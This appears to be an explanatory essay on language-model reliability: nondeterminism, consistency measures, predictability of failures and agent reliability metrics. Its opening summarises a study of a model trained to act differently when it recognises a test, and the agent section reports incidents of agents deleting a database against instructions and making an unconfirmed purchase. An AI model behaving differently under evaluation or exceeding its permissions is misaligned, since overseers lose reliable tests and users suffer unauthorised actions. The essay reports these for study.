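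Language models are harder to inspect because their behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, not readable rules. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) tested one method on a model whose hidden behaviour they knew. They had trained it to add type hints, which label the kinds of data a program uses, when it recognised a test but not in ordinary use. When they altered its internal activity to suppress that recognition, it wrote code as it would in ordinary use, even when the prompt contained a clear sign of a test.

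This is good evidence that the method can work, but the researchers had created the behaviour and knew what change to look for. If a tester suppresses the apparent awareness in an ordinary model and sees no change in behaviour, the model may behave the same way whether or not it recognises a test, or she may have suppressed the wrong thing. She can partly distinguish these explanations by checking whether the model has become worse at telling tests from real conversations.

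## Language models that give different answers to the same question

Language models can give different answers even when the input is exactly the same. Some of this variation is deliberate, because the software picks words partly at random. The rest comes from rounding errors in the computers that run the model.

### How a model chooses each token

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and each model has a fixed list of them, usually tens or hundreds of thousands long. The model writes an answer by repeating four steps:

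1. The model takes in the question and whatever it has written so far, and calculates a score for every token on its list.
2. A formula turns the scores into probabilities.
3. A program called the decoder picks one token.
4. The decoder adds that token to the text, and the model starts again from step 1.

If token i has the score zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / (e^(z₁/T) + e^(z₂/T) + … + e^(zₖ/T))

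T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token, and a high one spreads it out. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) give the example of a customer-service system with four possible next tokens, scored 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The table shows the probabilities they calculate and the resulting chance that two runs pick the same token.

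| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask for clarification | Deny the request | Agreement probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | 0.32 |

Even a small chance of differing at each token adds up over a long answer. If two runs had a 99% chance of producing the same token at each step, they would have only about a 13% chance of still matching after 200 tokens.

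At a temperature of zero, the formula would divide by zero, so programmers treat that setting as an instruction to always pick the token with the highest score. This removes the random choice, so the same question should produce the same scores and therefore the same answer every time.

### Why the order of additions matters

In practice the scores can change slightly from run to run, because computers store most numbers to a limited number of significant digits. Take a computer that keeps only three and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4:

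(1,000 + 4) + 4 = 1,000 + 4 = 1,000

1,000 + (4 + 4) = 1,000 + 8 = 1,010

In the first line, 1,004 rounds down to 1,000 each time, so neither 4 changes the total. In the second, the two 4s add up to 8 first, and 1,008 then rounds up to 1,010.

Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab summed eight numbers in 10,000 random orders. The numbers add up to exactly zero, but the computer produced 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

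Errors this small usually don't change the text. But when two tokens have almost the same score, an error can change which one scores higher. The model then continues from a different text, and its later scores can differ by much more. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the effect on several kinds of graphics chips, the processors that run most language models. The variation was negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. The variation also affected the text at temperatures above zero.

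### How other users' requests change the order

According to Thinking Machines Lab, the calculations that language models use to produce text do not depend on which of a graphics chip's cores finishes first. The lab therefore rejects the common explanation that answers differ because the chip divides a sum among its many cores and adds the parts in whatever order the cores finish. When its engineers repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip, the result was identical every time.

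They found that the order in which the numbers are added depends mainly on how busy the server is. A server groups requests from many users into a batch and processes them together. In a large batch, each core can calculate whole sums. In a small one, some cores would be idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and then combine the parts. This is faster, but it adds the numbers in a different order. One person's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at the time.

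The server is consistent if we count the whole batch as its input, just as a program that tosses coins is consistent if we count the seed as part of its input. But a user can repeat only her own request, not the rest of the batch, so she may get different answers to the same question.

Besides load, caching can cause a model to give different answers. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) studied requests sent one at a time, so the batch could not vary. Servers often store their work on the beginning of a prompt and reuse it when the same text comes in again. Reuse changes how many tokens the chip processes at once, which can change the answer.

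### The Thinking Machines experiment

Thinking Machines Lab tested how much the text varied by giving Qwen3-235B, a large model that anyone can download, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. Each answer was 1,000 tokens long.

The 1,000 answers included 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. Two answers picked at random would therefore match less than 8% of the time. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended partway through a sentence about a physicist's birth. At the 103rd token, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are correct, since Queens is part of New York City.

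The engineers then replaced the chip's kernels, the routines that compute these sums, with "batch-invariant" versions that add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

The fix made the model slower. On a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, the standard software took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each. The first version of the fix took 55 seconds, and an improved version took 42 seconds, about 60% longer than the standard software. The engineers had not tried hard to make it faster.

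A test from October 2026 supports their explanation. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, Suzuki (2026) ran Google's open model Gemma 4 on his own server and sent it 70 prompts, five times each, from eight senders at once. With batch invariance on, all 350 answers were identical to those the model gave to requests sent one at a time. With it off, the text varied on 58 of the 70 prompts, though nothing else about the server had changed. The run took 18% longer with batch invariance on.

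The slowdown can be much larger. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a case in which one user's request for repeatable output forced the whole batch onto the slower kernels and cut the server's output per second by 56%. The paper suggests that this is why engineers mostly use such modes for debugging and verification. Two widely used open-source programs for running language models, SGLang and vLLM, now offer such a mode. SGLang's builds on the Thinking Machines kernels, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). vLLM's is still in beta, according to its *Batch Invariance*.

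### Same text, same meaning or same decision

The way people use an answer determines which differences matter. Suppose a lender's program writes three letters refusing the same loan. Two give the applicant's low income as the reason, in different words, and the third gives her credit history. For its monthly statistics, the lender might need only the decision, which is the same in all three letters, but an applicant who wants to appeal needs to know the reason.

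A program can easily compare texts character by character, or decisions label by label. Comparing meanings is harder, because a person or another model has to judge whether two answers mean the same thing, and that judge can also be inconsistent.

Commercial services rarely repeat a long text exactly. *Ask Again* (2026) repeatedly put the same questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, and fewer than one pair of answers in 1,000 had identical text. The items ChatGPT listed were still very similar from answer to answer, scoring about 0.95 on a scale where 1 means identical lists, while Gemini's scored about 0.69. In *Cross-Model Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote 120 different texts in 120 runs at temperature zero, but in about 84% of cases it advised patients with medical conditions to do low-intensity aerobic exercise.

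Suzuki measured several levels at once. He built his 70 prompts from public US documents about blood glucose meters. Each prompt asked whether the documents met a requirement, and the model had to answer "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine", give a reason and quote its evidence. He tested seven commercial models, each through two routes, such as the developer's own service and a cloud company's. The table gives some of his results for five runs on one day, as the number of prompts out of 70 that produced at least one difference.

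| Model and route | Decision | Passages cited | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini API | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Amazon Bedrock | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude API | 4 | 11 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI API | 6 | 11 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude API | 11 | 23 | 70 |
| GPT-6 Luna, Azure OpenAI | 18 | 25 | 70 |
| Gemma 4, Suzuki's server, batch invariance on | 0 | 0 | 0 |

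GPT-6 Astra's text varied between runs on every prompt, but two runs gave the same decision about 95% of the time. An owner who needs only the decision might accept that level of consistency. An expert who checks the model's work has to rely on the evidence behind the decision, which varied more than the decision did.

Some of the differences were serious. One question was whether a study had used at least two meters and taken at least ten measurements per glucose level on each. In five runs, Claude Opus 5.5 answered "Satisfied" once, "Not satisfied" once and "Cannot determine" three times. It cited different studies from the same document for the two definite answers.

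Suzuki works for a company that sells a repeatable system of this kind, and nobody outside the company has reproduced his results for that system. His tests of the commercial services are easier for others to check, because any customer can send the same request twice.

### What customers can control

Most customers cannot choose a temperature of zero on the newest models. The GPT-6 and Claude 5.5 models in Suzuki's test rejected the setting. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* says that the model ignores custom temperatures. The company's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.6 Flash* recommends adjusting the amount of reasoning or requiring a fixed answer format instead.

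Neither requesting a fixed format nor reducing a model's reasoning guarantees the same answer. Suzuki requested a fixed format throughout. When he also set the models' reasoning to the lowest available level, their decisions changed on more prompts in seven of the eight deployments that allowed it. For GPT-6 Luna on OpenAI's own service, the number rose from 14 to 42.

Customers who want to know how consistent a service is therefore have to test it themselves, through the route they will use and on more than one day. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted a temperature of zero on both routes, but its answers varied much more on one than on the other. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same decision in all five runs on each day, but its decision changed between the first day and the second on one or two prompts, depending on the route.

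Five runs are also too few to rule out occasional changes. A model that gives a different answer 45% of the time would still give its usual answer in all five runs about 5% of the time.

### Rewording the question

Repeating a question exactly does not show whether a model would answer the same way if the question were phrased differently. A model with batch-invariant kernels might always answer yes to "Can I return this coat?" and no to "Am I allowed to send this coat back?" Its agreement probability is 1 for each wording, but two customers who each chose a wording at random would get the same answer only half the time.

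Strictly speaking, the two wordings are different inputs, so the model is still consistent. An owner who wants customers with the same problem to get the same answer has to test for that separately. Keeping the order of additions fixed would not help, because the model calculates different scores for different words.

*Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) describes a test in which researchers wrote 15 prompts about bird flu and five variants of each, then sent every prompt and variant to each model 30 times. The repeats of one prompt show how much the answers vary by chance, so a tester can see whether changing the prompt adds to that variation.

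### Why a majority vote can make a model worse

A model that gave the same answer to every wording of a question could still be wrong every time. Running a model several times and taking the most common answer makes the result more consistent, but makes it more accurate only for some questions.

Suppose a question has one right answer and one wrong answer, and each run is independently right with probability p. A majority of five runs is right if at least three of them are, which has the probability

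10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If p is 0.6, this comes to about 0.68. If p is 0.4, it comes to about 0.32.

| Number of votes | Chance of being right if p = 0.6 | Chance of being right if p = 0.4 | Agreement probability in either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 0.52 |
| 5 | 68% | 32% | 0.57 |
| 25 | 85% | 15% | 0.74 |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 0.96 |

On the harder question, an owner who measured only consistency would see it rise from 0.52 to 0.96, but the chance of a right answer would fall from 40% to 2%. She cannot tell from the votes alone which column applies, so she has to check some answers against a source she trusts.

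When a question has several possible wrong answers, voting can help even if the model gives the right answer less than half the time, as long as the right answer is the most common one. If the right answer comes up 40% of the time and three wrong answers come up 20% each, the right answer will almost certainly win a large vote.

The formula also requires the success rate for a single question, and an average over many questions can be misleading. A model might always get the same 60 questions out of 100 right and the other 40 wrong. Its average would be 60%, but voting would not improve it, because every run would give the same answers. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which copies of the same model often failed together, which makes calculations that treat them as independent too optimistic.

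Overall scores can hide inconsistency. In *CatchBench* (2026), which tests whether models can find the step where an AI agent went wrong, two runs of Claude Opus 5 both scored 0.452 but gave different answers on 9 of the 126 cases. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) avoids this problem by repeating multiple-choice questions and scoring consistency and correctness separately.

### When repeatability is worth its cost

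Suzuki argues for exact repeatability in regulated work. Medical device manufacturers in the EU must keep technical records for at least ten years. If an expert relied on a model's assessment, an auditor could run the system again and check that it still produces the same text from the same documents. Repeatability also makes the effects of a change easier to see. When Suzuki moved his system to a different type of graphics chip, 34 of 776 decisions changed, and he could trace each difference to the stage where it began. If the system's output had already varied between runs, he would have needed many runs to tell the effects of the new chip from ordinary variation.

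Programmers want a model to give the same output for the same input because a fault that disappears when they rerun the program is hard to find. This matters more when the model controls an agent, because a different token can lead to a different action.

An auditor who only needs to know what the expert saw could read a stored copy of the assessment, which costs far less. Suzuki considers this weaker evidence, because a copy cannot show that the system still works as it did. But exact repetition is also possible only for a limited time, because companies withdraw hosted models at a few months' notice and chips go out of production.

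Variation is useful in other tasks. Someone who asks for ten slogans wants ten different ones, and Hydari and Iqbal note that always taking the most likely token can make text repetitive. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against deterministic output in general. Variation also helps when a program can check the answers. If a model has a 10% chance of writing code that passes a set of tests, 20 independent attempts have about an 88% chance of including at least one that passes, while 20 identical attempts would be no better than one. Users can also treat disagreement between runs as a sign that an answer is doubtful.

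A language model's answers can be both varied and repeatable. A fixed seed makes the decoder's random choices repeatable, provided the scores are also the same each time. vLLM's instructions for its batch-invariant mode use a temperature of 0.7 with a fixed seed. A writer could use ten seeds to get ten different drafts, and an auditor with the same software and hardware could reproduce each of them exactly. Commercial services do not yet offer this dependably. The OpenAI and Google services in Suzuki's test accepted a seed, but their answers still varied.

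## Can people predict where a language model will fail?

People who give work to a language model need some idea of whether its answer will be good, though they rarely need to know its exact words in advance. An average success rate is little help with any particular question.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates the problem with six imaginary self-driving cars. All six have the same average performance, 62.5%. They differ in how easily an observer who knows the road and the weather can forecast which trips will fail:

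- Car A's success depends on how winding the road is, and car B's depends on the fog. A simple formula with one input can forecast either.
- The success of cars C and D depends on both bends and fog, so the formula needs two inputs.
- Cars E and F fail in patterns that no simple formula captures, if there are any patterns at all.

In an extreme version, car A always succeeds on the straightest five-eighths of roads and always fails on the rest, while car F fails at random on three in eight trips. A passenger with a map can predict the result of every trip in car A, and she can avoid failure by taking it only on the straightest roads. For car F, her best forecast is success every time, which will be right 62.5% of the time, and she can avoid failure only by staying at home.

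### Forecasting the result instead of the behaviour

The paper calls the quality of a result its validity, V, which can cover correctness, safety or anything else the owner cares about. For a task i, a system s and a user u, the true probability of each outcome is p(V | i, s, u). A forecaster makes an estimate of this probability, p̂, before the system runs.

Forecasts need a score. One option is the Brier score, the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower is better. Unpredictability is then

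Q = min E[S(p̂(V | i, s, u), v)]

where S is the score, v is the actual outcome, E is the average over the conditions of use, and the minimum is over a chosen family of forecasters. The family might be ordinary people, or formulas that use only one fact about the road. Q is the error that remains when the best forecaster in the family has done her best.

In the extreme version, car A has a Q of 0 for formulas that use road bends. For car F, the best forecast is 0.625 every time, which gives

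0.625 × (0.625 − 1)² + 0.375 × (0.625 − 0)² ≈ 0.23

As with Go programs, results are often easier to forecast than behaviour. A passenger in a self-driving car cannot foresee every small manoeuvre on a trip, but she only needs to forecast whether she will arrive safely.

Sometimes it is easy to predict what a program will do but harder to predict whether it will be right. The paper describes a program that sends every customer complaint to the same department, which is the right one for 15% of them. Anyone can predict where the program will send a complaint, but predicting whether that is correct requires working out where the complaint belongs. The paper puts the best possible accuracy for predicting correctness at 70%. That looks too low, because someone who predicted failure every time would be right 85% of the time, although they would not identify any of the complaints that the program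 sends to the right place.

### The case for predictability over performance

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* argues that developers should prioritize forecasting a system's validity over its performance. Users who can tell where a system will fail can decide when to rely on it, and a human supervisor needs some warning to take control in time. Legal liability often depends on whether someone could have foreseen the harm. Operators can also keep a system out of conditions where the forecast risk is too high.

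Predictability can't take absolute priority over performance, because a system that always fails is easy to predict. The researchers recognise this and propose balancing the two. One way is to find the system's "validity envelope", the largest set of conditions in which its average performance stays above one limit and the forecast error stays below another. The owner then uses the system only inside the envelope.

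One example comes from a competition in which AI agents had to complete navigation tasks. An entry called Sparklemotion succeeded more often than one called Juohmaru, but forecasters found its successes much harder to predict. An owner who weighed both success rate and predictability might prefer Juohmaru.

Forecasts for that competition did not need much information. A forecaster who used only the success rate across all entries had a Brier score of 0.248 (lower is better). A program that also used the agent's identity and three facts about each task, including the reward's size and distance, scored 0.154.

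### Errors on questions that people find easy

A user of a language model has no list of the conditions in which it is likely to fail. She might instead judge by difficulty, expecting the model to fail on questions she finds hard and succeed on those she finds easy.

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested how well this works. "Reliable" in their title means that errors follow a pattern people can understand and allow for, which is closer to predictability for users than to consistency. They studied 32 models released between 2020 and 2023, from OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the BLOOM family, on five kinds of task:

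- adding numbers of up to 100 digits
- unscrambling anagrams
- naming the largest city within some distance of another
- answering science questions
- transforming information, such as putting a patient's drugs in alphabetical order

Each question had a difficulty score from 0 to 100, which was the percentage of people the study's participants would expect to fail it. For addition, the score depended on how many times a person has to carry a digit. The researchers asked the models each question in 15 natural wordings and classified the answers as correct, incorrect or avoidant. Avoidant answers included refusals and replies that did not address the question.

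Difficulty was a useful guide on average, since nearly all the models gave fewer correct answers as questions got harder. But there was hardly any level of difficulty at which a user could stop checking. Zhou and colleagues found only one exception, GPT-4's nearly perfect answers to easy science questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty. No LLaMA model got 60% of the easiest questions right on any of the five tasks, after allowing for guessing in science.

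Developers had also trained the later models to follow instructions and give helpful answers. These models avoided fewer questions and were right more often, but they also gave plausible wrong answers more often. Users can easily predict that an early model will get a sum wrong if it fails at nearly all of them, and nobody would use it as a calculator. People are more likely to use a later model that way if it can add 50-digit numbers, so they would not expect it to get 3,913 + 92 wrong.

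In a separate experiment, people who judged whether the models' answers were correct often overlooked errors on difficult questions. Users therefore faced unexpected errors on easy questions, and they had trouble spotting errors on difficult ones even though they expected them there.

These findings are now dated. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of examples of the same problems in newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They call the examples anecdotal, so the collection shows that such errors still happened but not how often. Those models are also several generations old, and their error rates can't be used to predict those of current models.

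### How people generalise from a few answers

Users also learn from experience. Someone who sees a model solve a physics problem may conclude that it can do elementary arithmetic, but conclude nothing about its knowledge of Japanese literature. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call this kind of inference the human generalization function.

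They show that a more capable model can do worse in use if people generalise wrongly from its answers. In their example, one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable calculus. Suppose there are 100 questions of each kind. A user who correctly recognises that the first model can do only arithmetic gives it the 100 arithmetic questions and gets 100 right answers. If she concludes from a few good answers that the second model can do all mathematics, she gives it all 300 questions and gets 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones.

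In use, the broader model's success rate is 67% and the arithmetic model's is 100%, although the broader model can answer everything the arithmetic model can. Whether the user is worse off with the broader model depends on the cost of mistakes. If a right answer is worth $1 and a wrong one costs c dollars, she gains $100 from the arithmetic model and 200 − 100c dollars from the broader one, so she does better with the arithmetic model if a mistake costs more than $1.

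To find out how people generalise, Vafa and colleagues ran an online survey with questions from 79 tasks in two standard sets of AI tests. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. Each participant did this 15 times, and the researchers collected 18,972 examples.

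For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimates. The changes they did make followed a pattern, and BERT, a small language model, learned to predict from the text of the two questions which pairs would lead to a change. It did so better than larger and newer models.

The researchers then used these predictions to estimate which questions people would give to different models. Larger models did better when the penalty for mistakes was small. When the penalty was large, the largest models, such as GPT-4, could do worse than smaller ones, because people became overconfident about them after seeing a few answers. This result comes from simulated choices after short interactions, so it may not apply to someone who has used the same model every day for a year.

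*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* summarises work by Dreyfuss and Raux on how people decide whether to give tasks to an AI. They ran two online experiments and a real-world test with a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Participants judged the AI as they would a person. One mistake on a question they considered easy made them distrust it, and one success on a hard question made them trust it too much. They then tended to give the AI every task or none.

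Their forecasts had an average Brier score of about 0.25, compared with 0.15 for a well-calibrated forecaster. Someone who answered "50%" every time without reading the questions would score 0.25.

People can also judge an answer after seeing it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024) compared people's confidence in the answers of three language models with the models' internal confidence. People's confidence generally matched the models' accuracy less well than the internal confidence did, and it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Both gaps narrowed when people saw explanations chosen to reflect the model's confidence. The first gap did not close completely, but the improvement suggests that part of the problem was how the models presented their answers.

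### Forecasts by other programs

A model's failures may be predictable even though people forecast them poorly. A program trained on the model's past successes and failures may find patterns that users miss. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* calls such a program an assessor.

An early assessor predicted whether four versions of GPT-3 would succeed at reformatting data. Its developers used it to reject any request with an estimated chance of success below 1%. This rule rejected 46% of the requests the models would have got wrong and 1.5% of those they would have got right, which raised the success rate from 55% on all requests to 69% on those accepted. The models' own confidence predicted success slightly better, but measuring it required running the model on every request.

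ADeLe (AI Evaluation with Demand Levels), a method published in 2025, forecasts success from what each question demands. It works in three steps:

1. An automated procedure rates each question on 18 scales, such as how much knowledge or quantitative reasoning it requires.
2. The assessor learns from a model's past results which levels of demand it can usually meet.
3. For a new question, the assessor uses the ratings to estimate the model's chance of success before the model runs.

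The researchers tested ADeLe on 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, with questions from 20 benchmarks. They compared it with an assessor that used a numerical summary of the question's words and with a small language model trained to make the same forecasts. The table gives averages across the 15 models. The ranking score is the chance that an assessor gives a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong, so guessing scores 0.5. Calibration errors are in percentage points.

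| Basis of the forecast | Ranking score, familiar tasks | Ranking score, unfamiliar tasks | Calibration error, familiar tasks | Calibration error, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of demands (ADeLe) | 0.84 | 0.81 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Summary of the words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| Trained language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 4.3 | 7.5 |

On familiar tasks, the trained language model ranked questions as well as ADeLe did. ADeLe's advantage was greater on tasks missing from the training data, which matter more to an owner whose users keep asking new things. This suggests that the ratings capture something that carries over between kinds of task.

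The low calibration error doesn't show that the assessor can tell which questions the model will fail, because an assessor that gave every question the model's average success rate would also be well calibrated. With a ranking score of 0.81, the assessor still puts about one pair in five in the wrong order. The unfamiliar tasks came from the same 20 benchmarks, and people's requests at work may differ from those benchmarks more than the benchmarks differ from one another.

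The best model in the test, OpenAI's o1, got 84% of the questions right. ADeLe's ranking score for o1 fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.81 on unfamiliar ones, and its calibration error tripled to 3.3 points. ADeLe's forecasts were still good by the standard of the human experiments, although the scores aren't directly comparable because the questions were different.

### Feeling able to predict a system

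Users may feel that they understand a system but predict its behavior poorly. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) developed a questionnaire in *Perceived System Predictability* to measure this feeling separately from how accurately users predict. People rate their agreement with six statements from 1 to 7, including "I can tell which responses the system will likely give", and their score is the average rating.

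The researchers first tried the questionnaire on 200 people, who watched a fictional program sort coloured shapes into two classes. Scores varied with how many examples people had seen and how consistent the program was, as they should if the questionnaire measures what its designers intended.

Another 200 people took part in the main experiment, which used a simple program that labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative by adding up scores for the words. The program makes odd mistakes, such as labelling "Wasn't good…" as positive. Participants saw 20 of its decisions and then predicted the label it would give new sentences, whether or not that label was right. Afterwards they filled in the questionnaire.

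Some participants saw a version in which random noise changed the word scores. They predicted the program less accurately but felt just as able to predict it, even though the examples included repeated sentences that could have revealed its inconsistency. Schuff and colleagues suggest that people relied on their own sense of whether a review was positive, which they could not do with abstract shapes.

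Some participants saw explanations showing which words had influenced each of the program's decisions, either as a heatmap over the text or as a bar chart. Those who saw heatmaps felt more able to predict the program than those who saw bar charts with the same information, but they did not predict it more accurately.

Across all participants, the correlation between the feeling and the share of correct forecasts was only 0.05, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. In a statistical analysis that also accounted for trust and other factors, the feeling was associated with somewhat better forecasts, and greater trust in the program was associated with less accurate ones.

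The experiment did not involve a language model, whose fluent answers might widen or narrow the gap between how predictable users find a program and how accurately they predict it. Still, the experiment gives owners a good reason to test users' forecasts directly. An owner who only asked users whether they found the program predictable would have missed the effect of the noise.

### Are rare, scattered errors better than frequent, predictable ones?

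An owner might reasonably object that what matters is how often a system fails. If one model makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 answers and another makes 100, choosing the second because its mistakes are easier to predict may seem perverse.

How useful it is to predict a model's mistakes depends on what people can do with the predictions. Suppose an insurer is choosing between two models to answer 1,000 customer questions. Each wrong answer that reaches a customer costs $100. An employee can check an answer for $5, and we assume for now that the employee corrects every mistake in the answers checked. One model makes 20 mistakes that nobody can predict. The other makes 100, but an assessor can pick out 150 questions that include 95 of them.

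| Checking policy | Model with 20 scattered mistakes | Model with 100 predictable mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | $2,000 | $10,000 |
| Check 150 answers | $2,450 | $1,250 |
| Check everything | $5,000 | $5,000 |

For the scattered model, 150 random checks would find only three mistakes on average, so the insurer is better off checking nothing. For the other model, the 150 checks cost $750 and the five remaining mistakes cost $500, which makes it cheaper to use even though it makes five times as many mistakes.

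That result holds only if a mistake costs between $50 and $850. Below $50, the scattered model is cheaper because few mistakes are worth preventing. Above $850, the insurer should check every answer from either model, so the total is $5,000 for both. The scattered model is also far better when there is no time for checks, as on a phone call, unless the insurer can send the 150 risky questions straight to an employee.

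The assessor also has to find at least 88 of the 100 mistakes in 150 checks for the predictable model to be cheaper. ADeLe's ranking score on unfamiliar tasks was 0.81. If its scores for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, an assessor with that ranking score would find only about half of the mistakes in 150 checks, for a total cost of about $5,700. The cheapest policy would then be to check about 530 answers, at a total cost of nearly $3,800, but the scattered model would still be the better choice.

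The same would be true if the employee were careless. Even with the excellent assessor in the table, the predictable model stays ahead only if she catches at least about 92% of the mistakes in the answers she checks. Zhou and colleagues found that people often miss errors on difficult questions, and those may be the very questions an assessor sends them.

Predictable failures can also help an attacker, as KataGo's did. If an insurer's model always mishandled one kind of claim, dishonest customers who found out before the insurer's assessor did could exploit it.

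## AI agents: measuring success, consistency and rule-following separately

An AI agent often acts before anyone can check its work, because it completes the task itself by searching a database, running code or issuing a refund, whereas an insurer can have an employee check a chatbot's answer before a customer sees it. In 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database although its instructions forbade this, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. An average success rate would count each incident as one failed task, the same as a minor error such as misnaming a folder.

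In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) at Princeton University start from incidents like these. They measure consistency, robustness, predictability and safety separately from success. They call the four together "reliability", so their term is much broader than consistency.

### Fifteen models and two sets of tasks

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two existing benchmarks:

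- GAIA consists of questions that require several steps, such as browsing the web, reading a spreadsheet and doing a calculation. The researchers used 165 of them, the benchmark's validation set. People typically get over 90% of GAIA's questions right. An answer counts as correct if it matches a stored answer, apart from differences in format.
- τ-bench (tau-bench) simulates an airline's customer service. The agent talks to a simulated customer and can look up, change or cancel bookings. It succeeds if the database ends up in the required state.

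Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton group used only the remaining 26. Wrong answer keys distort measured calibration as well as the success rate, because an agent that confidently solves a task but is marked wrong looks overconfident. Removing the faulty tasks improved the agents' measured calibration.

Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it, so the remaining variation came mainly from rounding and server load. They also reworded the instructions, caused faults in the agents' tools, changed the format of the data and asked the agents how confident they were. A language model, GPT-4o, then checked the records of the runs for broken rules.

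### How the consistency score relates to agreement

Suppose an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs on one task. Its consistency score for that task is

C = (2p − 1)²

and its overall score is the average across tasks. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time.

This is the agreement probability on a different scale. Two runs agree if both succeed or both fail, so

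A = p² + (1 − p)² = 1 − 2p(1 − p)

Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives

2A − 1 = 1 − 4p(1 − p) = 1 − 4p + 4p² = (2p − 1)² = C

When a task has only two possible results, the agreement probability A cannot fall below 0.5. The Princeton consistency score rescales the range from 0.5–1 to 0–1. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on a task therefore has an agreement probability of 0.82 but a consistency score of 0.64. Comparing the two kinds of figure requires converting one to the other's scale.

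Computing the score from five runs also makes an agent look a little more consistent than it is. If four of the five succeed, the formula gives (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. But only six of the ten pairs of runs agree, which gives an estimate of 0.6 for A and therefore 0.2 for C. On a task where the agent's true chance of success is 50%, five runs produce an average score of 0.2 when the correct value is 0. The bias matters less for comparing models, since every model had five runs.

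The consistency score counts all failures on a task as the same result. An agent that gives five different wrong answers to a question therefore gets full marks, as does one that fails every task in the same way.

Rabanser and colleagues also compare how the agent worked across runs. One measure compares how often it used each type of action, and another compares the order. If an agent searches, reads, edits and tests in one run, and searches, edits, reads and tests in the next, the first measure gives 1. The second gives 0.5, because turning one sequence into the other takes two changes out of four steps. A further measure covers variation in time and cost, which matters to an owner setting a budget if the same request costs a few cents one day and several dollars the next.

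### pass^k: the chance that every attempt succeeds

A customer-service agent meets the same request many times, and its owner may want to know how likely it is to get it right every time. The measure for this is pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. It comes from the 2024 paper that introduced τ-bench. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

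pass^k = pᵏ

The tester averages pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, over a set of tasks. Pass@k is the chance that *at least one* of k attempts succeeds, which is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ if each attempt independently succeeds with probability p. Programmers use it when they can generate several solutions and keep one that works.

Two agents can both average a 90% success rate over ten tasks in different ways. The variable agent has a 90% chance of solving each task. The fixed agent always solves nine of the tasks and never solves the tenth.

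| Measure | Variable agent | Fixed agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 90% | 90% |
| All eight attempts succeed (pass^8) | 43% | 90% |
| At least one of eight succeeds (pass@8) | Almost 100% | 90% |
| Agreement probability | 0.82 | 1 |
| Princeton consistency score | 0.64 | 1 |

The variable agent's 43% is 0.9⁸. The fixed agent's 90% is the average probability over ten tasks, nine with a probability of 1 and one with a probability of 0.

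These two agents are the extreme cases. An owner who knows only that an agent succeeds 90% of the time on average can conclude only that its pass^8 is between 43% and 90%. It cannot be higher because p⁸ is never larger than p. It cannot be lower because the curve of p⁸ bends upwards, so spreading the same average unevenly over the tasks can only raise the result.
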